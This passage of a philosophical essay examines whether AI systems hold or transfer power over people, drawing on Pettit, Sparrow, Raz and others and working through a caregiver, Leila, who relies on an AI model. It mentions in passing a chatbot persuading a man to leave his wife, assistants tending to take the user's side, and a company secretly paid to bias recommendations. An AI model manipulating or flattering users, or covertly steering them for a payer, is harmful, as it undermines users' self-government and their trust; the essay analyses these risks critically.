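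Robert Sparrow applies Pettit's point about the kind master to AI systems, which he thinks could themselves be masters. In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, he imagines a superintelligent system that cares about people and treats them well. He argues that if it could interfere with our choices whenever it liked, we would be like the pets of a kind owner.

Pettit accepts that companies can dominate people, even though a company doesn't have a mind of its own in the ordinary sense. This weakens the objection that a machine can't dominate anyone because domination requires a will and machines don't have one. The philosopher Christian List, who wrote a book with Pettit on group agents, has argued that AI systems and companies are both non-human agents. If pursuing goals in a reasonably consistent way is enough to be an agent, some AI systems may qualify. Kolodny could still deny that Luna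 ranks above its staff, as he does for companies.

Whether Luna has a will matters less at the shop, because the lab can overrule Luna, replace it or switch it off. The lab controls any power Luna has over the staff, so the staff should worry about what controls the lab. Sparrow's argument applies to a system that nobody can overrule.

Authority is a separate matter. Joseph Raz thought a directive could bind people only if it was, or was at least presented as, someone's view of how they should behave. A traffic light has no views, so drivers who stop at red are obeying the state that put it there. Luna's instructions might bind the staff in the same way, because the lab has told them to follow Luna. The comparison isn't perfect, since an official decided that red means stop, while perhaps nobody at the lab thought about who should work on Saturday. But employees often accept orders from a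 deputy their employer has appointed, without the employer having to approve each one.

Suppose an ordinary chatbot persuades a man to leave his wife, and he soon regrets it. Nobody at the company that runs the chatbot had a view about his marriage or wanted this result, so by Abizadeh's welcome test the company didn't exercise power over him, although its product helped cause what he did. If the chatbot isn't an agent either, he may have lost some control over his life without anyone gaining it, which is another counterexample to the transfer claim. The company does have a different kind of power, because it can change how the chatbot answers millions of people with marriage problems.

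### One user and seven questions

Leila looks after her father, who has had a stroke. For six months she has asked an AI assistant about nearly everything and almost always done what it recommends. It wrote an appeal that got an insurer to pay for her father's physiotherapy. It also writes her messages to her brother, Sam, who she thinks should help more. Sam says the assistant runs her life, while Leila says she finally gets things done.

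Sam and Leila mean different things by "power", as the climber's brother and her climbing partner did. Sam means who decides what Leila does, while Leila means what she can bring about. The assistant can't make her act against her will, but it does get her to do things she otherwise wouldn't have done.

There is no fixed amount of power to divide between Leila and the assistant. The insurer lost something when she won, because it had to pay for her physiotherapy. But Leila gained the treatment without giving up any power over the appeal, since she had never been able to write a good one herself.

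Comparing what she can do without the assistant now with what she could do six months ago gives different results for the appeal and the messages. She couldn't write an appeal then and still can't, so she is no worse off in that respect. But she used to write to Sam in a few minutes, and now she stares at his messages for an hour if her phone is flat. If that lasts, she has lost an ability she had.

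Her agreement is mostly valid. She knows she is talking to software, nobody pressured her, and she can stop at any time. But she doesn't know that chatbots tend to take the user's side, so she hasn't really agreed to hear only her own version of the quarrel with Sam. She can check the appeal against her father's medical records but has no similar way to check the assistant's opinion of her brother.

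Leila has less control over the company that provides the assistant. She can switch to a competitor, which gives her some protection. But suppose a chain of care homes paid the company to have the assistant recommend its homes. She might never notice, and then she wouldn't know she had a reason to switch. By Pettit's test, even if the homes were good, the company would have a power over her that she doesn't control, unless a regulator or a court could stop it.

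Whose judgement she acts on also depends on the task. She read the appeal, corrected two dates and could explain why her father needed the treatment, so she was carrying out her own plan with help. But when Sam asks why she called him selfish in the message, she can say only that the assistant thought he was. Westlund would say that she isn't governing herself when she sends it, because she can't give her own reasons for what it says.

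This also affects Sam, who never agreed to argue with a chatbot. It might affect other families too. If thousands of people send in well-written appeals, the insurer may start using AI to reject them, and someone who writes her own letter could then have a worse chance than before. Kulveit and colleagues raise a much larger version of this worry in their argument about gradual disempowerment.

Leila has more power over her father's care than she had six months ago and probably less over her relationship with her brother, so whether the assistant reduced her power depends on the task. For the messages, it matters most whether she can still write them as well as she could before. If she spends a week writing to Sam herself and finds it as easy as it used to be, she hasn't lost the ability, though she may still regret what she sent. For her father's care, it matters most who controls the company.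 If it is secretly taking money from care homes, she still has the physiotherapy, but she is choosing his care at the company's mercy. To discover that, someone would have to inspect how the company trains the assistant and who pays for its recommendations, because a week without her phone wouldn't reveal it.
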